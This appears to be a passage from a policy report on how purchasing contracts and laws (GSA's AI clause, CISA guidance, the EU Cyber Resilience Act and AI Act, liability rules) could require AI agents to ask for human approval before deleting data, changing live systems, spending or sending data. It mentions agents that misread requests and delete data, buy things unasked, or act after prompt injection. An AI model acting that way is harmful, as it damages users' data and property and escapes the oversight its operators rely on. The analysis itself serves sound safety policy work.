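A large buyer may also want fewer safeguards. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates government-wide contracts, proposed AI contract terms in March 2026. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause*, that draft would have barred an AI system from refusing a request because of the vendor's discretionary policies. GSA dropped the term in June. The draft followed the government's public break with Anthropic, which had resisted the Pentagon's demand to use its models for any lawful purpose,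 according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). An agency in a hurry could similarly use contract terms to press a vendor to remove approval prompts.

### What the purchasing rules contain

The main American text for private and public buyers is CISA and FBI's *Secure by Demand Guide* (2024), which expands the 2023 guide's advice to customers. Federal purchases also fall under three sets of rules. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) directs agencies on software security through Vought's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026). GSA's AI clause took effect on 19 October 2026. FedRAMP, which certifies cloud services for federal use, publishes the *Secure Configuration Guide* (2026). In Australia, the Digital Transformation Agency has added guidance on agents to the government's technical standard for AI,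 and the Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* includes questions for vendors.

| Text | Does it bind? | Whom it covers | Defaults and human approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 guide, advice to customers | No | Organisations that buy software | Prefer products that are secure by default; nothing on approval |
| *Secure by Demand Guide* | No | Organisations that buy software | Questions on default passwords and login protection; nothing on approval |
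| OMB memorandum | Yes | Federal agencies | Nothing on either |
| GSA's AI clause | Yes, once in a contract | Vendors that sell language-model products to the government | Notice when safeguards weaken; guidance on configuration |
| FedRAMP's rules | In part | Providers of certified cloud services | Secure defaults recommended for administrators' accounts; nothing on approval |
| Australian addendum on agents | Best-practice guidance, alongside existing legal duties | Australian government agencies | Clear decision points, approvals and human oversight |
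| Australian Signals Directorate's advice | No | Organisations that use AI for cyber defence | Conservative configurations; human approval for high-impact actions |

#### Questions for vendors

CISA and the FBI suggest that buyers question vendors before a purchase, put security requirements in the contract and keep assessing the product afterwards. They observe that buyers tend to pay more attention to how a vendor protects its own offices and networks than to the security of its products. Their suggested questions include whether multi-factor authentication is on by default at no charge. They also want vendors to supply logs of configuration changes, which would show when someone loosened an agent's approval setting.

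CISA's *Priority Considerations for Operational Technology Owners and Operators When Purchasing Digital Products* (2025) applies the approach to industrial equipment. One of its twelve subjects is "Secure by Default," which has buyers ask whether the manufacturer has eliminated default passwords and whether it disables older insecure protocols by default.

The Australian Signals Directorate comes closer to addressing agents. It wants customers to buy only products that are secure by design, and to require human approval for "high impact or state-changing actions". Read literally, "state-changing" includes every file edit, so this requirement would produce many of the prompts that a short minimum is meant to avoid. The directorate's questions for vendors cover how the product discourages blind trust in its output, how a customer can restrict or disable it, and whether its logs are sufficient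 to reconstruct an incident. They don't cover the approval default, but a buyer could add a question about it: "If we install the product and change no settings, which actions need a person's approval?"

#### US federal rules

Until January 2026, agencies had to obtain a signed statement about secure development from the producer before using certain software, as Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) explains. OMB withdrew that requirement, calling the process "unproven and burdensome". Agencies must still keep an inventory of their software and develop assurance policies to match their risks, but the old form is optional. OMB's criticism has some merit, because a signed form is weak evidence of security. However, separate policies divide the government's buying power. A vendor that receives a different request from each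 agency is more likely to meet those requests through settings than by changing its product.

GSA's clause recombines some of that power. The law firm Alston & Bird says the clause is intended for GSA's government-wide contracts, through which many agencies buy. It explicitly covers agents that process government data, the law firm Wiley reports in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Vendors must supply guidance and technical means where compliance depends on how the customer configures the product. The clause also overrides conflicting commercial terms, including those a user accepts with a click. That could limit the effect of dialogs like the one in which Claude Code users accept responsibility for bypass mode.

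Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that a vendor must tell the government within seven calendar days about any material change that reduces "safety guardrails or behavioral constraints". The government can also test the model and suspend its use at any time. Most buyers have weaker powers, but the government and a vendor could still disagree about which changes must be reported. When Anthropic replaced routine approval prompts with an automated reviewer, it presented the change as a safety improvement, and by that reasoning it would have had nothing to report. The deadline also appears to let vendors give notice after a change has taken effect.

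GSA reached this text after two rounds of public comment. The March draft would have required vendors to enable human oversight by government officials, according to Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026). Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the June version, and one concern was that it might exclude open-source AI (Will, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, 2026). GSA issued the final clause as a deviation from its own regulations, so it applies before formal rulemaking, but GSA can rescind it.

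FedRAMP's rules require providers to write a secure configuration guide and make it available to customers, but only recommend that they set administrator and other privileged accounts to secure defaults when creating them. This nearly reverses the 2023 doctrine, which puts secure defaults first and expects hardening guides to shrink. The recommendation on defaults probably wouldn't cover an ordinary developer's account, where an agent usually runs. The guide must explain security settings that only top-level administrators can operate, so it would seem to cover a control that removes an agent's permissive modes. FedRAMP also recommends a release history of the secure defaults, which would let buyers see when a vendor had loosened one.

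#### Australia and the UK

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency wants government agencies to build clear decision points and approvals into the work of AI agents, and to be able to shut them down quickly. As an example of oversight, though, it describes a "human-on-the-loop" model, in which the agent runs by itself while people watch and intervene when needed. An agency with this kind of oversight could still discover a deletion only after it happened, so its purchasing contract would need to name the actions that require approval beforehand.

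The UK's NCSC signed the 2023 guide, which includes advice to customers. The British government's *AI Playbook* of February 2025 tells departments to keep meaningful human control at the right stages, and its Software Security Code of Practice, published that May, is voluntary for vendors. Neither makes a particular approval default a condition of sale.

### A specimen requirement

The following illustrative text is not quoted from any existing contract. It turns the four high-impact actions proposed earlier into a condition of sale.

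1. *Default.* When the buyer installs the product and changes no settings, the agent waits for a person's consent before it permanently deletes data, changes a live system, spends money, or sends anything to a new recipient or destination. Each request states the target and the consequence.
2. *Control.* Only the buyer's administrators can turn these requests off. Other staff and the agent itself cannot.
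3. *Notice.* The supplier gives 30 days' written notice of any release that would remove a request or let software answer it. The buyer's existing behaviour stays in place until the buyer accepts the change.
4. *Evidence.* Before the sale, and before each such release, the supplier provides test results from an installation with no settings changed, and lets the buyer repeat the test. The buyer receives a log of every request, answer and change of setting at no extra charge.

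### The specimen applied to one purchase

In October 2026, GSA expanded its agreement with Anthropic to give federal agencies a 40% discount on usage of Claude models, with no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). Suppose an agency with 200 developers uses the discount to run Claude Code as Anthropic documented it on 24 November.

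Claude Code would fail the first clause, because in auto mode the classifier can allow a deployment without anyone's approval. The agency's administrators could remove auto mode, but developers would then get routine prompts that the clause does not require. Rules that force a prompt before certain commands should work for deployment if the agency always deploys with the same command. They are less reliable for deletion, so the agency would do better not to give the agent the password that permits it. The clause should therefore also accept a product in which the agent cannot perform the action at all.

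Either solution would protect the agency while leaving Anthropic's default unchanged. The clause as written would require Anthropic to deliver the product already configured, and the cheapest way to do that is to create a separate government configuration. A fifth clause could require the supplier to publish any difference between its approval defaults for the government and for the public. The supplier could still keep different defaults, but it might find it awkward to explain why consumers get less protection. Requiring identical defaults would go further, though a public buyer may struggle to justify conditions on products it isn't buying.

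The second clause needs less work, because administrators can already remove the auto and bypass modes. Anthropic would still have to show that developers cannot override the individual rules. In August, it came close to meeting the specimen's notice terms, because enterprise customers at first had to opt in to the new default. The specimen would make that opt-in a permanent right. It would also require the supplier to give notice whenever software starts answering a request that used to go to a person, so the parties would not have to argue over whether the change reduces safety.

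Testing would be affordable for this buyer. If a tester tries each of the four actions in five ways, at half an hour per attempt and $60 an hour, one round costs $600. Twelve rounds a year would cost $7,200, or $36 per developer. For a firm with five developers, the same tests would cost $1,440 per developer, so small buyers need someone else to test for them. GSA could run each round once on behalf of all agencies and publish the results.

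Without a minimum purchase, the agency can leave whenever it likes, but it also promises Anthropic little revenue in return for special terms. GSA is better placed to ask for them because it negotiates for the whole government. Zava (2026) suggests in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that private companies borrow the structure of GSA's clause for their own renewals, without assuming that they have GSA's bargaining power.

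### Can buyers enforce such a rule?

Many purchasing departments lack the expertise to judge a vendor's security. CISA (2024) observed that acquisition staff often understand general security requirements but frequently do not assess suppliers' practices. CISA offers a software acquisition guide for buyers who are not cybersecurity experts. The specimen's first clause suits such buyers, because anyone can see whether an agent waits before deleting a test file. Measuring how often an automated reviewer misses a dangerous command takes much more skill. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that vendors' claims and demonstrations are not enough, and advises organisations to test AI tools in their own environment before relying on them.

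A requirement can also become outdated before the contract ends. Claude Code's approval default has already changed once, and if a contract required "Manual mode" by name, the vendor could redefine what that mode does. A requirement that describes results should last longer, but it could still become outdated if automated reviewers prove better than people even at judging high-impact actions. The buyer should then be free to accept automated review at renewal, based on the tests that the fourth clause provides.

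Small vendors may find the paperwork harder than adding the approval prompts. GSA's clause adds duties to vet subcontractors and report material violations within 72 hours, which a company with a legal department can handle more easily than a start-up. A purchasing rule could therefore strengthen the largest vendors even if its security terms are reasonable. The buyer can reduce this burden by running the tests itself instead of demanding an expensive audit. For an open-source agent with no company behind it, the firm that installs and supports the software could take on the contract's duties.

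The hardest problem is that employees can install an agent without asking the purchasing department. They then get the consumer default, which a vendor with two editions has not changed. The Australian Signals Directorate tells organisations to prevent staff from sharing sensitive information with unapproved AI tools, including consumer services. An organisation can block some of these tools on its own network and computers, but it has little control over a contractor's laptop. Strict rules may make the problem worse if the approved agent is so tiresome that people prefer their own. A requirement limited to four rare prompts gives people less reason to switch.

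## What does the law already require of defaults, and what would a legal minimum add?

A purchasing rule protects only the organisations that buy under it. A law on product defaults would also cover agents that employees or families install on their own. The closest existing law is the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), which sets security requirements for hardware and software on the EU market. It makes a version of secure by default compulsory, with fines for violations.

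### The rule on defaults

Annex I, Part I, point 2(b) of the Cyber Resilience Act, reproduced in Danish Standards' *Cyber Resilience Act and the horizontal standards* (2025), requires makers to supply their products "with a secure by default configuration" and to let users reset a product to its original state. The maker's own assessment of the security risks determines what this means for each product.

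The Act covers a wider range of threats than the 2023 guide from CISA and its partners, which was concerned with malicious actors. Danish Standards lists the definition of a cyber threat as "any potential circumstance, event or action" that could harm computer systems, their users or other people. An agent that misreads a request and deletes the wrong emails could therefore count as a threat even though nobody attacked it.

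Several other points in the same annex matter for agents. Each applies only where the maker's risk assessment shows that it is relevant.

| Point | What the maker must do | Possible meaning for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 2(b) | Supply a secure default configuration and a reset | A safe approval default |
| 2(f) | Protect data, programs and settings from changes the user has not authorised | No unrequested deletions; no changes by the agent to its own permissions |
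| 2(j) | Limit attack surfaces | Few tools and connections switched on at first launch |
| 2(k) | Reduce the impact of an incident | A sandbox |
| 2(l) | Record relevant internal activity, unless the user opts out | A log of actions and approvals |

Point 2(f) comes closest to requiring human approval, because it depends on what the user has authorised, but it doesn't define how specific the authorisation must be. If a developer asks an agent to "clean up" a project and it overwrites the project's history, the developer and the vendor could disagree about whether the request authorised the change.

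### Which agents are covered

The Act applies to software that a user obtains and runs on their own side, and generally not to software that runs elsewhere and that the user merely accesses. The European Commission clarified this boundary in guidance on 27 July 2026, which Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act European Commission finalises guidance* summarises. Applied to agents, it gives roughly these results:

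| Agent | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Coding agent that the user installs | Yes, if the vendor supplies it commercially |
| Agent in a browser extension | Yes, on the same condition |
| Cloud agent with its own installed app | Probably |
| Cloud agent that people use only through a browser | Generally not |
| Open-source agent that makes its publisher no money | No |
| Open-source agent that supports a paid service | Probably |

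Claude Code and Codex are installed programs, so the main rule covers them. It probably also covers the servers they rely on, because under the Act a product includes remote processing that its maker designed and that the product needs for one of its functions. The review of actions on Anthropic's server in auto mode seems to fit that description.

It is harder to tell whether the Act covers cloud agents. OpenAI's Dots work on remote computers, but if a user controls one through a phone app, the app is a product and the remote service is arguably part of it. The Act's recitals give a similar example of a mobile app that depends on a database run by the app's maker. A competitor whose agent works only in a browser could offer the same functions without being covered by the Act. Another EU law, on network security, applies to larger cloud providers, but it concerns how they manage risks to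 their own services.

Whether the law covers an open-source agent depends on whether its publisher earns money through it. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), free software can still count as commercial if its publisher uses it to earn money from another product. OpenAI publishes the code of Codex's command-line program, but people commonly use it with a paid OpenAI service, so publishing the code probably doesn't exempt it. The main rule doesn't cover a free agent with no such business behind it, though a foundation that supports the project may have lighter duties as an "open-source software steward". A company that builds the free agent into something it sells is responsible for that product and must check its components.

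### How a maker decides what is secure

The Act doesn't prescribe a method for assessing risk, as the European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) explains. Whatever method the maker of a coding agent chooses, it has to cover the following steps:

1. Describe what the agent is for and how people can reasonably be expected to use it.
2. Identify what could go wrong, such as prompt injection or an unintended deletion.
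3. Decide which requirements apply, and justify leaving any out.
4. Choose the protections and the default, and record the reasoning.
5. Update the assessment as threats and uses change.

National authorities can ask for these records. That would give them a vendor's reasons for its approval default and the evidence behind it, which outsiders now lack.

Expected use matters as much as intended use. The European Commission says in its FAQ that makers of professional tools must allow for the possibility that non-professionals may use them. Vendors of coding agents should therefore plan for users who cannot tell what a shell command does. They may also have to plan for loose approval settings. Anthropic advises people to use bypass mode only in isolated environments, but it found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in that mode, so it would have difficulty arguing that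 such use is unforeseeable.

Permissive modes are not illegal in themselves. The Commission accepts that a maker may sometimes have good reason to let users weaken a product's security, such as compatibility with old systems. The maker must include the added risk in its assessment, take specific measures against it and give users suitable instructions. A warning alone may not be enough. According to Sorena AI's *EU Cyber Resilience Act FAQ Secure by Default* (2026), the Commission said in its March 2026 draft guidance that user information cannot make up for shortcomings in a product's design.

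Orrick reports that under the final guidance, makers must judge risk against the level of security the Act requires, whatever their own risk tolerance, business strategy or costs. If the available protections are inadequate, the maker may have to change what the product does. Cursor's maker said it left Workspace Trust off because it disabled other features that users wanted. Under the Act, that reason would not be enough by itself, and the maker would have to show that something else made the product secure.

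None of this requires an approval prompt. The European Union describes the requirements as "objective-oriented and technology-neutral", so a maker could rely on a sandbox or an automated reviewer instead. Anthropic could cite its tester study to argue that automated review is the more secure default. Another vendor could cite auto mode's poor results on ambiguous requests and ship with prompts on, and both might comply. The Act therefore supports the weaker conclusion from the 2023 guide discussed earlier, that a powerful agent needs some effective protection as shipped.

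No official text appears to have applied the rule to approval settings. The Commission's examples of secure defaults are a cryptographic library that ships with outdated algorithms disabled and a microcontroller that ships with its network interfaces off. The Commission updated the FAQ in July 2026, and the new entries listed in Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026) cover access to data and health records. The *Secure by Design and Default Playbook* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, gives small companies practical steps for applying the two principles. A separate ENISA paper on advanced AI (2026) calls for "human-gated AI workflows" in incident response and threat modelling, but this is advice on how security teams should work and sets no default for products.

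The Act may also affect approval settings indirectly. Companies that sell software in the EU will have to check the outside components they include, and a coding agent can add such components without anyone noticing. Bristows' *Does the Cyber Resilience Act outlaw AI vibe-coding?* suggests telling coding tools to ask for permission before they add one. To meet its own duties, an operator may therefore want stricter approval prompts than the vendor's default.

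### Custom products, updates and older versions

A maker and a business customer can agree to depart from the secure default if the product is "tailor-made" for that customer. The Commission says in the FAQ that this narrow exception could cover software built for one company's closed network, but not a customer-management system that many businesses buy with minor changes. A standard coding agent with a few altered settings would presumably not qualify. The vendor would then have to deliver the agent in a secure state, though the customer could loosen its settings afterward.

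Makers of components are responsible only for the configuration they deliver. A vendor that sells a toolkit for building agents must make the toolkit's default secure, and a company that turns off approvals in its finished product is responsible for that choice.

Orrick notes that versions of a program with different configurations or functions should count as distinct products. A vendor that ships a strict agent to governments and a loose one to consumers therefore couldn't use the strict version to defend the loose one. It could reuse parts of its risk assessment only where the differences don't affect security.

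The Act could also discourage vendors from loosening a default in an update. An update that creates security risks the maker did not foresee in its original assessment may count as a "substantial modification", and the maker must then assess the product again as if it were new. Removing a prompt before permanent deletions could qualify. Anthropic argued that making auto mode the default reduced risk, and by that argument the change would not require a new assessment. But makers must keep their risk assessments current either way, so an authority could at least ask to see the reasoning.

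Older versions may remain exempt from the rule for a long time. The main duties start on 11 December 2027, and downloaded software is dated from when its maker first offered that version. The March draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) gives an example in which two customers buy the same version two weeks apart, and both copies count as having entered the market on the first day. Minor updates do not change that date.

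If a vendor releases an agent with a loose approval default in November 2027, the Act's main duties would not cover that version, even for someone who downloads it in March 2028. A substantial modification would make the Act apply, but Orrick says the maker of a product from before the deadline would not then have to bring the whole product into compliance. A vendor could therefore argue that its old approval default remains exempt as long as it changes only other parts of the agent. This may give vendors a reason to adopt loose defaults before the deadline.

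### Reporting, fines and standards

One set of duties has applied since 11 September 2026. Makers must report security flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, and severe incidents that affect a product's security. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11 2026* (2026) notes that the duties cover products already on the market. For an exploited flaw, cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) lists deadlines of 24 hours for an early warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice and 14 days after a fix for the final report.

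A loose approval default could be such a flaw, since the Act defines a vulnerability as any weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. If criminals used prompt injection to steal passwords through an agent's permissive default, the vendor would struggle to justify not reporting it. This could weaken the defence Cursor's maker used in 2026, when it closed a report as merely "informative". A researcher's demonstration would not trigger the reporting duty, however, because the duty depends on actual attacks.

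Under Article 64, a maker that breaches the essential requirements faces a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher when turnover exceeds €600 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €250 million. Authorities can also have a product withdrawn from the market. They cannot fine open-source stewards.

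Most makers will assess their own compliance. The Act requires stricter checks for listed categories, which include web browsers and general-purpose smart home assistants but not coding agents as such. A browser with a built-in agent could fall into a listed category because of its main function, while a coding agent with the same powers would not.

Technical standards could make the duty more precise. If a maker follows a standard that the EU has formally recognised for this purpose, authorities presume that the product meets the requirements the standard covers. Cyberresilienceact.eu reported that no such standard was available for any product as of 27 July 2026. At the European Commission's *5th Meeting of the Expert Group on Cybersecurity* (2026) in June, officials said they were preparing a second request for standards, this time for products outside the listed categories. That could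 create an opportunity for a standard on agents. The Commission was also aiming to publish guidance by the end of 2026 on how the Cyber Resilience Act fits with the EU's AI Act, covering security requirements, compliance checks and incident reports.

### Human control in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These people must be able to ignore or reverse the system's output and to stop the system, and the design must help them stay aware of the tendency to trust automated output too much. These duties were to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the start to as late as December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

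Most coding and shopping agents are not high-risk systems under the AI Act. An agent that screens job applicants would be, but Article 14 doesn't specify an approval default. The provider can build human oversight into the system or specify measures for the customer to carry out. Neither Article 14 nor the May 2026 guidance on agents settles who should set the approval points.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act contains one firm approval rule. When an AI system identifies someone remotely from a face or another physical trait, nobody may act on the match until at least two people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border work. EU lawmakers have therefore required human confirmation for a specific action with serious consequences, but they have not done so for agents that delete data or change live systems.

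### Defaults in privacy and consumer law

Article 25 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, contains the closest equivalent to an approval default. By default, an organisation must not make personal data accessible to an indefinite number of people without the individual's intervention. In 2023, Ireland's regulator fined TikTok €345 million, partly under this article, over matters that included children's accounts being public by default.

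The rule is a poor fit for most agents, though. It places the duty on the organisation that decides how to use the data, which in the earlier example is the online shop, not the maker of its coding agent. It also requires intervention by the person whose data is at stake, so a developer's click on "approve" would not meet the requirement if the agent were about to publish a customer's address.

In the UK, rules in force since April 2024 ban universal default passwords on consumer devices that connect to the internet. Each device must have its own password or let the user choose one. The maximum penalty is £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The ban turned one of the security agencies' long-standing recommendations into law. That recommendation was well suited to a fixed rule because anyone can check whether a device complies, and no legitimate product needs a shared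 password. The ban covers physical devices, so it doesn't apply to an agent sold only as software.

The United States has no general law on secure defaults, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. In 2022, the FTC used this power against Epic Games for turning on voice and text chat by default for children and teenagers in its video game *Fortnite*. Epic agreed to pay $275 million over this and other complaints about children's privacy, and to keep chat off for young players unless a parent or teenager opted in.

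A separate $245 million settlement dealt with accidental purchases, which players could make by pressing a single button. Epic must now get a customer's affirmative consent before charging them. In 2016, a federal court found Amazon liable for billing parents for purchases that children made in apps without permission. If an agent bought things its user hadn't authorised, the FTC would have a similar case against the vendor. But a user who told the agent to "order more printer paper when we run out" has arguably consented in advance. The settlement is also only a warning to other companies, because its terms bind only Epic.

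European payment law goes further and requires customers to confirm individual transactions. For most online payments, the bank or card issuer must verify the customer with two separate proofs, such as a phone and a fingerprint, and link the approval to the exact amount and payee. This is close to the spending prompt in the proposed minimum, but the duty falls on the payment company, not the agent's vendor. An agent that pays by card in the EU will often trigger this check whatever its approval setting.

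Payment companies can skip the check for some purchases if they keep fraud low. The thresholds for online card payments are as follows:

| Largest payment without the check | Highest permitted fraud rate |
|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% |
| €250 | 0.06% |
| €500 | 0.01% |

The company needs a better record to exempt larger payments, and it loses the exemption if fraud stays above the limit. Lawmakers could do the same for agents by requiring human approval at first and letting vendors replace it once they show that another protection works well enough.

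### Liability after harm

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes companies pay for harm from defective products even if they were not negligent. It covers products that enter the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly includes software, whether installed or used in the cloud. An agent that falls outside the Cyber Resilience Act because it runs only in a browser is therefore still subject to this directive.

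If a product breaches mandatory safety rules and exposes someone to the kind of harm those rules are meant to prevent, the court presumes that the product was defective. Once the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act apply, an insecure approval default could trigger this presumption. Vendors cannot exclude liability for defective products by contract. Anthropic's dialog asking users to accept responsibility for bypass mode would therefore not stop an injured consumer from suing, though a court could reduce the compensation if the consumer was partly at fault.

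But only people can claim compensation under the directive, and only for certain losses. It covers injury, damage to property and the loss of data, but not property used exclusively for work or data used for professional purposes. A family might have a claim if an agent permanently deleted its photographs, but the online shop would have none under this directive if the agent deleted its customer database. The gym member who lost a place on the waiting list would have no claim either, because that is not one of the listed kinds of damage.

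The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make AI developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It looks better suited to the gym case because the harm fell on a stranger. But it might hold the wrong company responsible, since it would put pressure on Anthropic, whose model the agent was running, while OpenClaw's publisher controlled the approval setting.

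Under California law, since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend against a claim by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. This helps victims sue, but the law does not specify which actions need approval.

### Proposals for agents

The other main federal proposals pending in December 2026 concern the evaluation and release of the most advanced models. Their central provisions would regulate whether a company may release a model, not the approval default of a product built on it. The frontier AI laws that California and New York passed in 2025 likewise focus on large developers' safety plans and incident reports.

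Singapore has addressed approval settings more directly. In January 2026, its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a governance framework for AI agents that recommends checkpoints for human approval, particularly before high-stakes or irreversible actions. The framework is voluntary and mainly covers how organisations can deploy agents responsibly. Like the guidance from CISA and its allies, it could help a legislator decide which actions to list, but it doesn't require vendors to ship products with those checkpoints turned on.

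None of these measures would require every agent in a class to ask for approval by default before particular actions. A legal minimum would therefore be new, and lawmakers would have to choose how to write it.

### Three ways to write a legal minimum

A law could list the approvals, require a level of protection or make vendors pay for harm.

| | Fixed list | Outcome duty | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
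| What the vendor must do | Ship with consent required for listed actions | Make the product adequately secure by any suitable means | Compensate victims |
| How someone checks | Install the product and try the actions | Examine the vendor's tests and reasoning | Bring a case after harm occurs |
| Main attraction | Clear before release | Allows better protections | Needs no technical rule |
| Main weakness | Can become outdated | Vendors largely judge themselves | Misses many losses |

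The Cyber Resilience Act imposes an outcome duty, while the UK password ban works like a fixed list. Under a fixed list, it would be illegal for the agent fixing the online shop's bug to deploy the new code without asking, even if the code was perfect. Under an outcome duty, an authority would have to decide whether the vendor's automated reviewer was good enough at stopping bad deployments. That question is more relevant but much harder to answer, and two national authorities might answer it differently.

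Liability makes a vendor care about an accident only to the extent that it expects to pay. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a loose default causes one $20,000 accident per developer in 2,000 working days. In a year of 220 working days, the expected loss is $2,200 per developer. If the loose default earns the vendor an extra $40 a year per developer, expecting to pay just 2% of the losses is enough to make it unprofitable. But if the law excludes business data, as the EU directive does, the vendor expects to pay nothing under it and keeps the $40. Who can claim, and for what, therefore matters more than the size of the award. Liability is also a weaker incentive for a small vendor that would go bankrupt after one large claim.

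#### Freezing a poor control

The strongest objection to a fixed list is that it could stay in force after the technology it was written for has changed. Many organisations once made staff change their passwords every 90 days. In 2017, NIST advised against routine changes because people responded by choosing weaker and more predictable passwords, but some industry standards and company policies kept the requirement for years. A statute requiring a human to approve every deployment could similarly prevent the use of an automated reviewer that did the job better. This concern is realistic because automated reviewers already outperform inattentive people on routine commands.

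As the payment rules suggest, the law could require approval for the four high-impact actions by default, but let a vendor replace a prompt after showing in a standard test that its alternative lets through fewer harmful actions of the same kind. The vendor would have to restore the prompt if later results were worse. No such test exists yet, and auto mode's miss rate has varied widely between studies, so the choice of test could decide whether a vendor qualified. Until regulators agree on a test, the prompt would remain the default for these four actions.

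#### Cookie banners

EU law requires websites to get consent before they store most non-essential cookies, the small files that can track people's browsing. As a result, nearly every site added a banner, which many people dismiss without reading. A law requiring agents to ask for approval could fail in the same way.

One important difference between cookie banners and approval prompts is frequency. Someone who sees five cookie banners a day dismisses about 1,800 a year, while a developer who gets two approval prompts a week sees about 100. Cookie banners also concern a remote and abstract harm, whereas a good approval prompt names the database about to be deleted. A law that required approval for every command would be comparable to cookie banner rules, but one that required it for only four actions mostly would not.

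The incentives of websites and agent vendors are more alike, since many websites earn money when visitors accept tracking, and a vendor benefits when users approve quickly or turn the prompts off. In 2022, France's data protection authority announced fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook because they made cookies harder to refuse than to accept. A law on approval defaults would need a similar design rule requiring that "refuse" be as easy to select as "approve" and that the prompt state the action's target and consequence.

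The law should also avoid rewarding extra prompts. If a user's approval protected the vendor from liability, the vendor would have a reason to ask about everything, and users would soon stop reading. An approval could matter in court, but only if the prompt gave the user a fair chance to recognise the danger. To reduce repeated cookie requests, the European Commission proposed in the Digital Omnibus that people be able to set their preferences once in the browser. Agents could likewise accept specific permissions given in advance.

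#### Moving to unregulated tools

A strict law might also push people towards agents that it doesn't cover. The Cyber Resilience Act leaves out free open-source agents with no commercial purpose, and generally agents that run only in a browser. A developer whose regulated coding agent interrupts them all day could switch to an unregulated one within minutes. Vendors could also show the required prompts only to European users.

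The risk that developers would switch to tools the law doesn't cover is a better reason to keep the list of required questions short than to have no law. Few developers would change tools to avoid two clear questions a week, especially if they could lawfully turn the questions off. The law would still protect people who never change their settings, for whom defaults matter most. Lawmakers could narrow the gap in coverage by including browser-based agents, as the Product Liability Directive does, but volunteers who publish a free agent would be difficult to regulate without harming open-source development.

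### A standard under the existing Act

Europe may not need a new statute. The Commission could ask for a technical standard on agents under the Cyber Resilience Act, and the standard could list the four approvals as one way to meet the secure-by-default rule. Vendors that followed it would be presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. Since these standards are voluntary, a vendor with a better protection could use that instead if it documented why the product was still secure. Smaller vendors would get a clear rule, and vendors that wanted to drop the prompts would bear the burden of proof.

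EU countries cannot add their own security requirements for products that comply with the Act, at least on matters it covers, although governments and companies can still demand more in the products they buy. A French law requiring all coding agents to ask before deleting anything would probably conflict with this rule. The decision to require such a default therefore lies mainly with the EU institutions and the bodies that write the standards.

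Such a standard has little time to influence the first products under the new regime. The timeline in the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* lists a further set of standards as due on 30 October 2027, six weeks before the main duties begin. Vendors will have designed and tested most of their products by then. Without a standard on agents, each vendor will decide for itself what a secure approval default is, and national authorities will have to judge those decisions case by case.
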